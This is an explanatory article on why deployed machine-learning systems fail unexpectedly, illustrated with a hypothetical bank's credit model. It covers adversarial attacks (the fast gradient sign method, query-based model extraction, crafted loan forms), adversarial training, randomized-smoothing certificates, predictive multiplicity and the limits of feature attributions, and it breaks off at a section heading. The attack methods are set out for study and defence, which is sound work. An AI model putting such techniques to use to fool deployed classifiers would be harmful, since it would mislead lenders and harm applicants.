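# Unexpected failures of deployed machine-learning systems: adversarial attacks, irreproducible results and opaque decisions

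## What counts as an unexpected failure of a deployed system

Machine learning is a way of building software that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Lenders use it to score loan applicants, hospitals to read scans, and email providers to filter spam. Such a system can work well on average and still go wrong in ways its builders never intended. Someone may craft an input that changes the output, the same request may get two different answers, or the system may reach a decision that nobody can explain.

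Banks and their supervisors have long worried about unexpected failures. In *Model Risk and Machine Learning*, slides on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's website, Waller (2020) warned that decisions based on machine-learning models "fail in surprising and new ways". The slides list hazards including adversarial attacks, randomness in algorithms, lack of explainability and silent failure, which triggers no alert and is discovered only later, by audit, complaint or chance.

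A failure can be unexpected even when the type of problem is already known. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) counted more than 200 papers on adversarial attacks from the previous two years. A bank that installs a model today can know that such attacks exist, but it usually doesn't know which input will work against its own model.

### From past records to decisions

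A bank that wants to automate its decisions on personal loans could write rules, such as refusing anyone who missed two payments in the last year. A programmer can read such a rule and change it without touching the others. But lenders have moved towards models built on data, as *The Tyranny of Data?* (Lepri, Staiano and colleagues, 2016) describes. Automated scores have become a standard input into the pricing of mortgages, car loans and unsecured credit.

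To build a machine-learning model, the bank starts from its old loans. Each record pairs an applicant's details (income, debts, years in the job) with a label, here whether the person repaid. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. A simple model may have a dozen, a large neural network millions or far more. In the usual procedure for neural networks, training begins with random values. The function predicts the outcome for a small batch of old loans, the training program measures the error, and it shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Then comes the next batch, often through the whole set many times over. With n loans, details xᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, training looks for parameter values θ that make the average penalty small:

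(1/n) · Σ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here f is the model's prediction and L is the penalty for a wrong one. The bank then picks a cut-off and refuses applicants whose predicted risk is above it.

No one writes down a reason for refusing a loan at any point in this procedure. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) gives the usual definition of machine-learning systems as ones that learn from data without explicit programming, and the missing reason is an example of what that means. People choose the examples, the form of the function and the penalty, and the rest is calculated from those choices. The function returns a number that nobody chose, even for an applicant unlike anyone in the records.

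Before using the model, the bank tests it on loans kept out of training, to check that it has not merely memorised its examples. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) point out in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* that accuracy on held-out data is a fair guide only if the cases in use come from the same distribution as the training data, which is often not true. This mismatch is called distribution shift. A bank has it from the start, because it holds repayment records only for people it has lent to, while the model will score everyone who applies. Average accuracy on the test also does not show which applicants the model gets wrong.

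Deployment connects a model to the software, data feeds and staff through which people use it, and the deployed system is all of these together. In *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, a survey of published case studies, Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2022) divide the work into data management, model learning, verification and deployment, which includes monitoring and updating. They found that practitioners run into problems at every stage, and they warn against reading the stages as a timeline because in practice they overlap and feed back into each other. A bank's model, for example, is rarely finished, because someone will retrain it.

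### Three failures at one bank

Suppose the bank refuses an applicant. She applies again, changes the purpose of the loan from "other" to "home repairs", moves a small debt from one box on the form to another, and gets the money. Her ability to repay is exactly what it was. Her second form is an adversarial input, an input that someone crafted so that the model gives an output its operator did not intend. (Had she invented a salary, a human loan officer might have fallen for it too. The more telling case is a change that should make no difference and does.)

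In the spring the bank retrains the model with a few months of new records, and its measured accuracy stays the same. A man whom the January version approved applies again with identical details, and the April version refuses him. Sometimes there is a good reason, such as a wave of defaults in his line of work. If the reversal comes only from a different random start or a different order of the records, the bank has a reproducibility failure. Theorists call the underlying condition predictive multiplicity, which means that several models are about equally accurate but disagree about the same person.

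A decision is opaque when the people it affects, or those responsible for it, cannot find out how the system reached it. Suppose a customer is refused credit and asks the branch why, but the staff can see only a score and a cut-off. The output is clear ("credit denied", in the example that *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* uses), but it is often unclear which parts of the input led to it. The reason may also be one that no customer would guess. Lepri and colleagues mention card companies that cut a customer's credit limit because other people who shopped at the same places had repaid badly.

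The man the bank refused notices at once that he was given no explanation. The bank may never notice the edited form, and it will notice the reversal only if somebody compares the two versions case by case.

### Why an attack is also an unintended consequence

Attacks can seem out of place among unexpected failures, since an attacker acts on purpose. Siva Kumar and colleagues call failures caused by an active adversary "intentional failures" and those in which a system produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome "unintentional failures." This distinction is sensible for deciding who is to blame or whom to call first.

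Although the attacker acts intentionally, the weakness they exploit is usually unintended. No one at the bank decided that the loan-purpose box should be able to change the decision in a borderline case. Training gave that box some weight because it improved the average fit, and the weakness is a by-product. The attacker also doesn't have to break in. Siva Kumar and colleagues observe that someone who alters a query prepares the alteration offline and then submits it as a legitimate user would. An applicant who honestly corrects a slip on her form could send the same entries and get the same wrong approval. An exception is a model in which a malicious supplier hides a trigger before selling it, because the supplier designed that weakness.

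A white-box attack uses knowledge of the model's internals, while a black-box attack uses only queries and their answers. Queries alone can be enough to rebuild a model. In one case that Siva Kumar and colleagues cite, researchers used 1,150 queries to recover a model that classed people as good or bad credit risks, in under ten minutes. Anyone with such a copy can try different combinations of application entries on it until one is classed as a good risk, without sending the bank anything suspicious.

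This section distinguishes several terms because the evidence on each differs. A weakness is a property of the system, such as a score that a trivial edit can move across the cut-off, and it exists from training onward even if nobody finds it. An attack is a deliberate attempt to exploit a weakness. A failure happens when the system gives an output that its operator did not intend, with or without an attacker, and a failure mode is a way of failing that recurs. Harm is damage to someone, such as the bank losing its money or the applicant taking on a debt she cannot repay. An incident is one event in which the system caused harm or nearly did. The sequence from weakness to harm can stop at any point. If the applicant repays in full, there was a weakness, an attack and a failure, but no harm.

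Tan and colleagues draw a similar line between first-order risks, which concern the ways a system can fail, and second-order risks, which concern the effects of those failures on the world. Official definitions mostly concern the effects. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* limits incidents to actual harms and calls potential dangers "hazards". The draft summarised in techUK's *OECD incident report* (2024) covers the development and use of a system as well as its malfunction, so a system working as designed can still cause an incident. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists the harms as injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A mistaken but lawful refusal of a loan does not fit that list well, so a count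 of incidents under these definitions would probably miss most of what went wrong at the bank.

### Three senses of "reproducible"

Researchers use "reproducible" to mean at least three different things. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) call these, from narrowest to widest, repeatability, reproducibility and replicability. Repeatability means that the same people get the same result when they rerun the same code on the same data. Reproducibility means that another team reaches the published finding using the original data and code. Replicability means that the finding holds with new data, and possibly new code. Of the 101 papers Raff and colleagues reviewed, 12.9% were mainly about repeatability, 16.8% about reproducibility and 15.8% about replicability. More than half were about something else, such as how to choose between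 two models.

According to Desai and colleagues, one group of writers uses "reproducibility" for work with the original materials and "replicability" for work with new ones, while another does the reverse. In a survey at a conference on parallel computing, only 32% of respondents said that they could tell these two terms and a related third apart. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report requested by the US Congress, uses the first group's definitions. It says that one can often expect "near bitwise agreement" with the same data and code, but that a different result with new data need not mean that anyone made a mistake. For example, a credit model may do worse in another region because the borrowers there are different.

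Repeating a run of a deployed system can mean two things. The bank can send the same application through the finished model twice, and if the answers differ with all settings unchanged, the system shows nondeterminism. The bank can also train the model again. Desai and colleagues cite an experiment in which 16 training runs of LeNet5, a small and popular neural network, differed only in their random seed and ended with accuracies from 8.6% to 99.0%. That spread is extreme, and a bank would discard a model that scored 8.6%, so the more troublesome case is a retrained model that looks as good as its predecessor.

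*Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, a 2024 overview of barriers and drivers, notes that a result is more likely to repeat when the code, data and description are the same, but that it may still be wrong. Suppose the bank's records include the number of reminder letters sent to each borrower. Because reminders follow missed payments, the model would predict default very well on every rerun. But when someone applies for a loan, no letters have been sent yet. This problem is called data leakage, and rerunning the model cannot expose it.

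### Burrell's three sources of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its decisions, and much of the later literature starts from her account. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second is a lack of technical knowledge, since reading code is a specialist skill. The third is the scale and complexity of the model. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) describes this third reason as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale.

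The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Lepri and colleagues suggest addressing secrecy with laws that push decision-makers towards open code, lack of knowledge with education and independent experts who advise those affected, and complexity with simpler models that people can read, though these may be less accurate. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin as disputing that loss of accuracy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) presents COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, as a clear case of secrecy. A trade secret protects it, and Rost argues that any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if given access.

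*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds to Burrell's second category that even people who understand a large neural network in principle may be unable to examine it in practice, because it has too many connections and weights. If the bank's model were a large neural network, opening the file would not help the staff much.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) takes from Anders Søgaard a further distinction, between inference opacity and training opacity. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why a model gives a particular output for a particular input, which is the refused man's question. Training opacity means that they cannot say how the data produced the model's parameters, which is the question raised by the reversal between January and April. That question is hard to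 answer because training is sensitive to tiny changes in the data, even to the order of the records. The second and third failures at the bank therefore overlap.

If the bank published its model to end the secrecy, it would make the first failure more likely, because applicants would learn which boxes to edit. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, weighs this "gaming the system" among other objections and concludes that, for the time being, only oversight bodies should get full transparency.

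### What each kind of evidence can answer

Experiments mostly find weaknesses, while incident databases record events that somebody noticed and reported. A rate calculated from one therefore can't be used to estimate the rate in the other.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Under which assumptions must a failure be possible? | Can equally accurate models disagree about one applicant? |
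| Controlled experiment | Does a given change cause the failure, and how often under test conditions? | How many refusals flip after a small edit? |
| Independent re-analysis | Does a claimed result survive a check by outsiders? | Was the measured accuracy due to leakage? |
| Monitoring | How does a system behave over time in real use? | Do defaults drift away from the predictions? |
| Case report | Can the failure happen outside the laboratory, and through which steps? | How did one edited form get through? |
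| Practitioner survey | What do the people who run such systems notice and do? | Do staff compare old and new versions? |
| Incident database | Which kinds of harm do people report? | Did anyone file the wrongful refusal? |

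## What theory predicts about the three kinds of failure

A proof about machine learning covers every system that satisfies its assumptions, even those nobody has built or tested. Theory can therefore show that a failure must be possible, or rule one out, while an experiment covers only the cases someone tried. But the systems that banks and hospitals run tend to break at least one of a proof's assumptions, so the proof may not apply to them.

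### How tiny changes add up

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With n inputs x₁ … xₙ, weights w₁ … wₙ and a constant b, the score is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and a score above zero means, say, "approve". Suppose an attacker may change every input by at most a small amount ε. The score then changes by the sum of each weight times the change in its input. To push the score up as far as possible, the attacker raises every input with a positive weight by the full ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Now every term in the sum is positive, and the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight.

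*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this argument to explain why image classifiers fail on pictures that look unchanged to a person. Each input changes by at most ε, but the effect on the score grows with the number of inputs, n.

A linear model might have 10,000 inputs, one for each pixel of a 100-by-100 grey image, and weights that are all 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. If an attacker moves every input by 0.02 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.0. If the inputs move by the same amount in random directions, each contribution is still 0.0002 in size, but about half are negative and most of them cancel. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, which is 100 here, so the score shifts by about 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02, a hundredth as much.

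Many models turn the score into a probability with the logistic function, which converts −1 to 27% and +1 to 73%. The chosen changes raise an input's probability from 27% to 73%, while the random ones leave it at 27%. A tester who adds random noise to the inputs and sees no change has therefore learned very little about attacks.

Choosing the directions gives an advantage of a factor of √n, where n is the number of inputs. On a loan form with 16 boxes, that is only a factor of four, so the argument matters a lot for images and sound but rather little for short forms. The applicant who got her loan by changing the purpose and moving a debt relied on one or two boxes with a large influence on a borderline score, not on thousands of tiny effects added together.

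A neural network has no single list of weights to read the signs from. Goodfellow and colleagues used the slope of the network instead. Training already computes how the penalty L would change if each parameter moved slightly. The same calculation can show how L would change if each input moved slightly, and that list of slopes is the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. The attacker keeps only the signs and takes one step in the direction that makes the penalty worse:

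x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) )

This is the fast gradient sign method. For a linear model with a logistic output, it gives the worst permitted change exactly, because the gradient is a multiple of the weights. For a network it gives an approximation, which is good only if the network is nearly linear over the distance ε. Goodfellow and colleagues thought networks usually were, because engineers favour nearly linear designs, which are easier to train.

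*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested its main assumption. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and if the explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece or nearly so. But the path between them crossed many pieces, which were packed more densely in the fast gradient direction than in random directions. This counts against the explanation, though the attack can still work if neighbouring pieces slope roughly the same way.

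### Training against the worst case

If crafted inputs fool a model, one response is to train it on crafted inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote attack and defence as a single problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes that the attacker may make, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the permitted change δ that does the most damage to the current model. The outer part is training, which looks for parameters θ that keep this damage small. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of examples, then adjusts the parameters on the attacked versions.

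For a linear model, the inner maximum can be calculated exactly. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the attacker can always move the score 2.0 towards the wrong side of the cut-off, so adversarial training amounts to ordinary training with every score shifted by 2.0 in that direction. After training, no permitted change can cause an error on a case whose score is more than 2.0 on the right side of the cut-off.

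Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, because the penalty has many separate peaks within S. The fast gradient step searches for it in a single step. Projected gradient descent searches more thoroughly, taking many small steps and returning to S whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues started this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks it reached were all about equally high. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find a much higher peak, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

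The formula guarantees that no change in S can fool the model if the worst-case penalty is close to zero. But people can only estimate that penalty, and training rarely gets it near zero. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their best network classified only 46% of the images correctly under the strongest attack.

A second gap is in S, the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change every pixel by a small amount, and they called for broader notions of similarity between images. Real attackers can make any change that works. Moving a debt from one box to another changes two inputs by a large amount and leaves the rest alone, so training a model against small changes to every input doesn't guarantee that it will resist this one. A bank could add such edits to S, but only the ones it has thought of.

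### Useful features that people cannot see

The linear argument explains how small changes can move a score, but not why training would produce a model that reacts to them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such reactions help the model get ordinary cases right.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average is zero, and they write the two possible labels as y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, meaning the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input. A feature can be useful without being robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a model will learn fragile patterns as well as robust ones such as ears and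 tails.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues picked a wrong class for each training image, for example "cat" for a picture of a dog. They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on the altered images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

Every label in the new training set looked wrong to a human. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the network should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10% on CIFAR-10. It scored 63.3% when the wrong labels were chosen at random, and 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to a wrong answer. Normal training gave 95.3%. On a subset of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the three figures were 87.9%, 64.4% and 96.6%,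 in the same order.

They also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust model, which suggests that the weakness comes from the data as well as from the training method.

If this account is right, it also explains why an attack made for one model often works on another. Two lenders' models trained on similar records would learn similar fragile patterns, so an applicant could craft a form to fool a model she has full access to, then use it to fool a bank's model she has never seen. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on five network designs and found that those that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by attacks made for the original network.

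The researchers acknowledge limits to their claim. They cite Gabriel Goh, who found that a little information from robust features leaks into the randomly relabelled set, and Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that use no fragile features and from which a model cannot learn anything general. Fragile features are therefore enough to make a model vulnerable, but they do not account for every successful attack.

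*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are "useful". It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) considers inputs like Nakkiran's and calls them "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. Retraining from a new random start should remove many bugs and perhaps create new ones, but the network should relearn a fragile feature as long as the data contain it. If a bank retrains its model after an attack and the same attack then fails, the bank has some reason to think the attack exploited a bug.

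All of this evidence comes from images. Credit records may contain fragile patterns too, but nothing in these experiments shows it.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

If fragile features help with ordinary cases, giving them up should reduce accuracy on those cases. In an example with invented numbers, a lender predicts repayment from two inputs. The first averages +1 for people who repay and −1 for people who don't, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so it separates the groups better but on a much smaller scale. Both inputs follow bell curves and vary independently, and the two groups are equally large. An attacker can move each input by 0.2.

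| Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| First input only | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| Best combination of both | 98.7% | 7.6% |

A shift of 0.2 barely changes the first input but reverses the second. The lender can't have both high accuracy and high resistance with these data, and more data would not help, because the problem lies in how the two groups differ.

Ilyas and colleagues prove results for a general version of this setting, with two bell-shaped groups in any number of dimensions. Standard training finds the most accurate classifier, but that classifier is vulnerable because the distances that matter in the data differ from those used to measure the attacker's budget. Robust training makes the classifier less sensitive in the fragile directions, which reduces its accuracy. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion earlier.

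But the same paper gives a counterexample, a closely related setting in which many classifiers are perfectly accurate and at least one of them is also perfectly robust. The trade-off here comes from the training method rather than the data, because ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier and only robust training finds one that is both accurate and robust.

Measurements of how robustness affects accuracy are also mixed. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples lowered a network's ordinary error on handwritten digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks need much more capacity than ordinary ones, which suggests that some of the apparent loss of accuracy comes from using too small a network. So there doesn't seem to be a general law. Whether robustness lowers accuracy depends on the data, the permitted changes and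 the size of the model. For a real credit model, nobody knows the distributions well enough to calculate the effect in advance.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, still lists theoretical limits on robustness and trade-offs between desirable properties of AI systems among the field's key challenges.

### What a certified radius guarantees

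After adversarial training, a network can still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has found. Certification aims to rule out such attacks within stated limits. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to certify networks of any size without examining their internals.

It starts from any classifier f. To classify an input x, the system makes many copies of it, adds random bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ to every input of every copy, runs f on all of them and returns the most common answer. Small crafted changes drown in the much larger noise. If the most common class comes up with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, the answer provably stays the same for every change shorter than

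R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and length means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With two classes, the formula simplifies to σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies get the same answer, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst case. Among all classifiers that give the leading answer with probability p_A around x, the one for which that probability falls most when the attacker shifts the input is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to the shift. The fall is easy to calculate for this classifier, and if the leading answer doesn't change there, it doesn't change for any f. Cohen and colleagues also show that the formula is the best possible, since for any larger shift some classifier with the same probabilities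 would switch its answer.

In the example with 10,000 inputs, moving each one by 0.02 is a change of length √(10,000 × 0.02²) = 2.0, which the certificate of 0.64 does not cover. With σ at 0.5, a radius of 2.0 is four standard deviations, so to certify that radius the classifier would have to give the same answer on about 99.997% of the noisy copies. Establishing that with 99.9% confidence takes on the order of 100,000 copies, even if all of them get the same answer.

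More noise allows a larger radius but makes the inputs harder to classify. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, the best noise level for each radius gave these results:

| Radius | Correct and certified at that radius | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel completely, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255.

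The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same within the radius, and a confident answer can have a large radius even if it is wrong. The guarantee is also statistical, and Cohen and colleagues accepted a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was too large. The system abstains if no answer is far enough ahead, and an attacker can craft inputs that make it abstain most of the time.

The random noise used to defend against crafted inputs can also introduce some nondeterminism. Two runs on the same borderline input can end differently, one with an answer and the other with an abstention, unless the operator uses the same random numbers for both.

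Later work has eased some of the practical limits. The base classifier must do well on noisy inputs, which originally meant training it on them from scratch. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes denoised smoothing as a practical way to avoid that. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports efforts to certify regions of other shapes, since ordinary Gaussian noise gives only a ball around the input. A ball suits pixels fairly well but suits a loan form poorly, because the attacker swaps "other" for "home repairs" and a small amount of noise can't be added to a word.

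### Equally accurate models that disagree

The bank used two equally accurate versions of its model when it approved the man in January and refused him in April, and nobody had attacked either version. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) presents a method for measuring how many people are in his position.

Marx and colleagues start with a baseline model h₀, the one that the bank would normally use. The set of its competitors, S, contains all models of the same type whose error rate is at most a small amount ε higher than that of h₀ (this ε is unrelated to the attacker's ε). They then define two measures over S.

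Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competitor gives a different answer from the baseline:

(1/n) · Σ max over h in S of 1[ h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ) ]

Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that would change if the bank replaced the baseline with one competitor:

max over h in S of (1/n) · Σ 1[ h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ) ]

The bracket equals 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise. The formulas differ only in where the maximum is taken. Ambiguity takes it separately for each person, so the competitor can differ from person to person, while discrepancy uses the same competitor for everyone. Ambiguity is therefore never smaller than discrepancy.

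Two models that each make 100 errors on the same 1,000 applicants can disagree about at most 200 of them. When they disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so each disagreement accounts for one of their 200 combined errors. They disagree about 200 applicants if they have no errors in common, and about 40 + 40 = 80 if they share 60 errors. Marx and colleagues prove more generally that discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε, so a more accurate baseline lowers the limit on disagreement.

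With more than two models, the number of affected people can keep growing. Suppose ten models each make 100 errors on the 1,000 applicants, and no two models share an error. Each model is 90% accurate and any two disagree about 200 people, yet every applicant gets a wrong answer from exactly one model. Each applicant's result would then depend on which model the bank happens to choose. Real models share many of their errors, so this is an upper limit.

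Marx and colleagues give a small example in which linear models do reach the limit. Recast as a lending problem, it has 100 past applicants in four equal groups, described by two yes-or-no traits:

| Group of 25 | What happened | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trait | Defaulted | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| Second trait only | Repaid | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
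| First trait only | Repaid | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Both traits | Defaulted | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Each of the four models gets one group wrong. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is 100%. Better training would not remove these disagreements, because no linear model can be more accurate than these four.

On real data the effect is smaller but still large. For a dataset behind the COMPAS reoffending tool, Marx and colleagues found the linear model with the fewest errors, which got 32.7% of the training cases wrong. In theory, a competing model with an error rate within one percentage point of that could therefore change up to about 66% of the predictions. In practice, one such competitor changed 17%, and 44% of people got a conflicting prediction from at least one competitor. This second measure, called ambiguity,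 ranged from 4% to 53% over the eight datasets in the study. In predictions of violent reoffending, 72.9% of African-Americans got conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of white people.

These figures come from an exact search for the competitors that disagree most. A bank that retrains its model does not search for disagreement, so it may never arrive at such a competitor. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 models in a more ordinary way, by changing only the settings of a standard method, they found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7% on the same COMPAS data. The exact search is needed to find out whether a defensible model would have decided in a person's favour. Estimating whether the next retraining will reverse that person's result takes repeated training runs, whose outcomes theory does little to predict.

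The exact search also relies on assumptions that don't hold for many deployed systems. It handles linear models, but a neural network can represent far more functions and so probably has more competitors than anyone can list. It counts conflicts between yes-or-no answers, while many lenders use the score itself to set an interest rate. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) instead counts a conflict whenever a competitor changes a person's estimated risk by more than a chosen amount. The models also only have to be equally good on past data. If next year's applicants are different, one model may turn out to be clearly better, but the bank can't know in advance which.

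Applying a further criterion to competing models does not always leave just one. When Marx and colleagues used equal accuracy across ethnic groups as a tie-breaker on the COMPAS data, 102 models still came within 1% of the best. They recommend no general cure, but suggest that developers report ambiguity and discrepancy alongside test error, and consider giving the favourable answer to people on whom the models disagree, or not deploying the model at all.

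### What attribution scores can hide

When models make different predictions about a person, the explanations for those predictions also differ. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. But explanation has limits even when the bank has chosen one model and lets experts examine all of it.

The most common kind of post hoc explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its part in one decision. A refused applicant might read "income: −0.2, existing debts: −0.3". She will want to use these numbers to work out what to change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines when she can do so.

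Their results concern methods that have two properties, completeness and linearity, as the widely used SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. Each method compares the applicant with a baseline, such as the average over the training data or a single reference case. Completeness means that the inputs' numbers add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's number must depend only on its own function.

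A model with a single input shows the difficulty. Suppose the score depends only on income, the baseline income is 20,000 with a score of 0.3, and the applicant earns 50,000 and has a score of 0.6. By completeness, the attribution for income is 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3. This is true whether the score rises steadily between the two incomes or climbs to 0.8 at 45,000 and then falls, in which case earning slightly more would lower her score. The attribution depends only on the scores at the two incomes, so it doesn't show whether the score is rising or falling at her income. Linearity extends this to models with many inputs, because each input in a sum behaves as if it were alone.

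Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general version. Someone uses an attribution to decide between two claims about the model near this applicant, for example "a higher income raises the score" and "a higher income lowers it". Any rule based only on the attribution has some probability of recognising the first claim when it is true, and some probability of recognising the second when it is true. If each probability is taken for the model least favourable to it, the two add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves.

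This is because, for any attribution value and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both. Income can therefore help the applicant in one model and hurt in another, even though its attribution is the same in both. A rule based only on the attribution must give the same verdict for both models.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first, which nearly always holds, is that the input can vary around the applicant and the baseline includes cases outside that neighbourhood. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough for its output to vary freely away from the applicant. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this, but linear models, such as a bank's plain linear scorecard, do not. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to linear models, and their attributions are right.

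The theorem covers all the models that a neural network could represent, but training produces only some of them, and attributions may be more reliable for those. When Bilodeau and colleagues drew a curve at random from a family too simple for the theorem to apply, the attribution had the wrong sign with a probability between 25% and 50%. They also tested trained networks on eight standard datasets, where SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases.

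*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that the usual attributions fail even for very simple functions if just one group of inputs is correlated, so the trouble does not come from model complexity alone. It also shows that giving one number to a whole group of inputs can succeed where separate numbers for each input fail. For the bank, this could mean one number for "income and years in the job together", which is more truthful but harder for an applicant to act on.

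Bilodeau and colleagues don't conclude that explanation is hopeless. The gradient, the slope of the score at the applicant's position, gives the right answer for small enough changes. That is little help to someone wondering about a pay rise, but larger changes can be tested directly by changing the input and running the model again.

They calculate how many runs this takes. Suppose the score can't change faster than its input, and the test checks whether moving one input by up to 5% can change the score by more than 1%. Trying n random values never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five runs are enough for a 92% chance of detection. The number of runs needed rises steeply when inputs have to change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten inputs.

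A handful of runs of the model would answer most questions that a refused applicant would ask. The obstacle is then getting access to the model, which the bank may restrict for fear that applicants would game it.

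## Experiments that attack models with crafted inputs

A proof can show that some crafted input makes a model fail without identifying that input. In an attack experiment, researchers act as the attacker, search for such inputs and measure how often they succeed. The success rate depends on the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources, and on what the researchers count as a success, so it means little without these details.

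The attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer, which is usually harder to get. Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box attackers into those who see the model's scores and those who, like a refused loan applicant, see only its final answer. The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by much the same properties. Attacks on images are limited by the permitted size of the change and the amount of computing. Text has no natural equivalent of a tiny change to every pixel, so attacks on text are limited mostly by the number of attempts.

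The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the number of successes divided by something. Some researchers divide by attempts, others by sessions with several attempts each, and others by targets, counting a target as lost if any of k attempts worked. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 1%, the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, so either figure can accurately describe the same system, depending on whether it is reported per attempt or per 100 attempts. Measured rates tend to climb more slowly than the formula predicts because real attempts are not independent, as some targets resist nearly every attack.

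### From altered pictures to altered road signs

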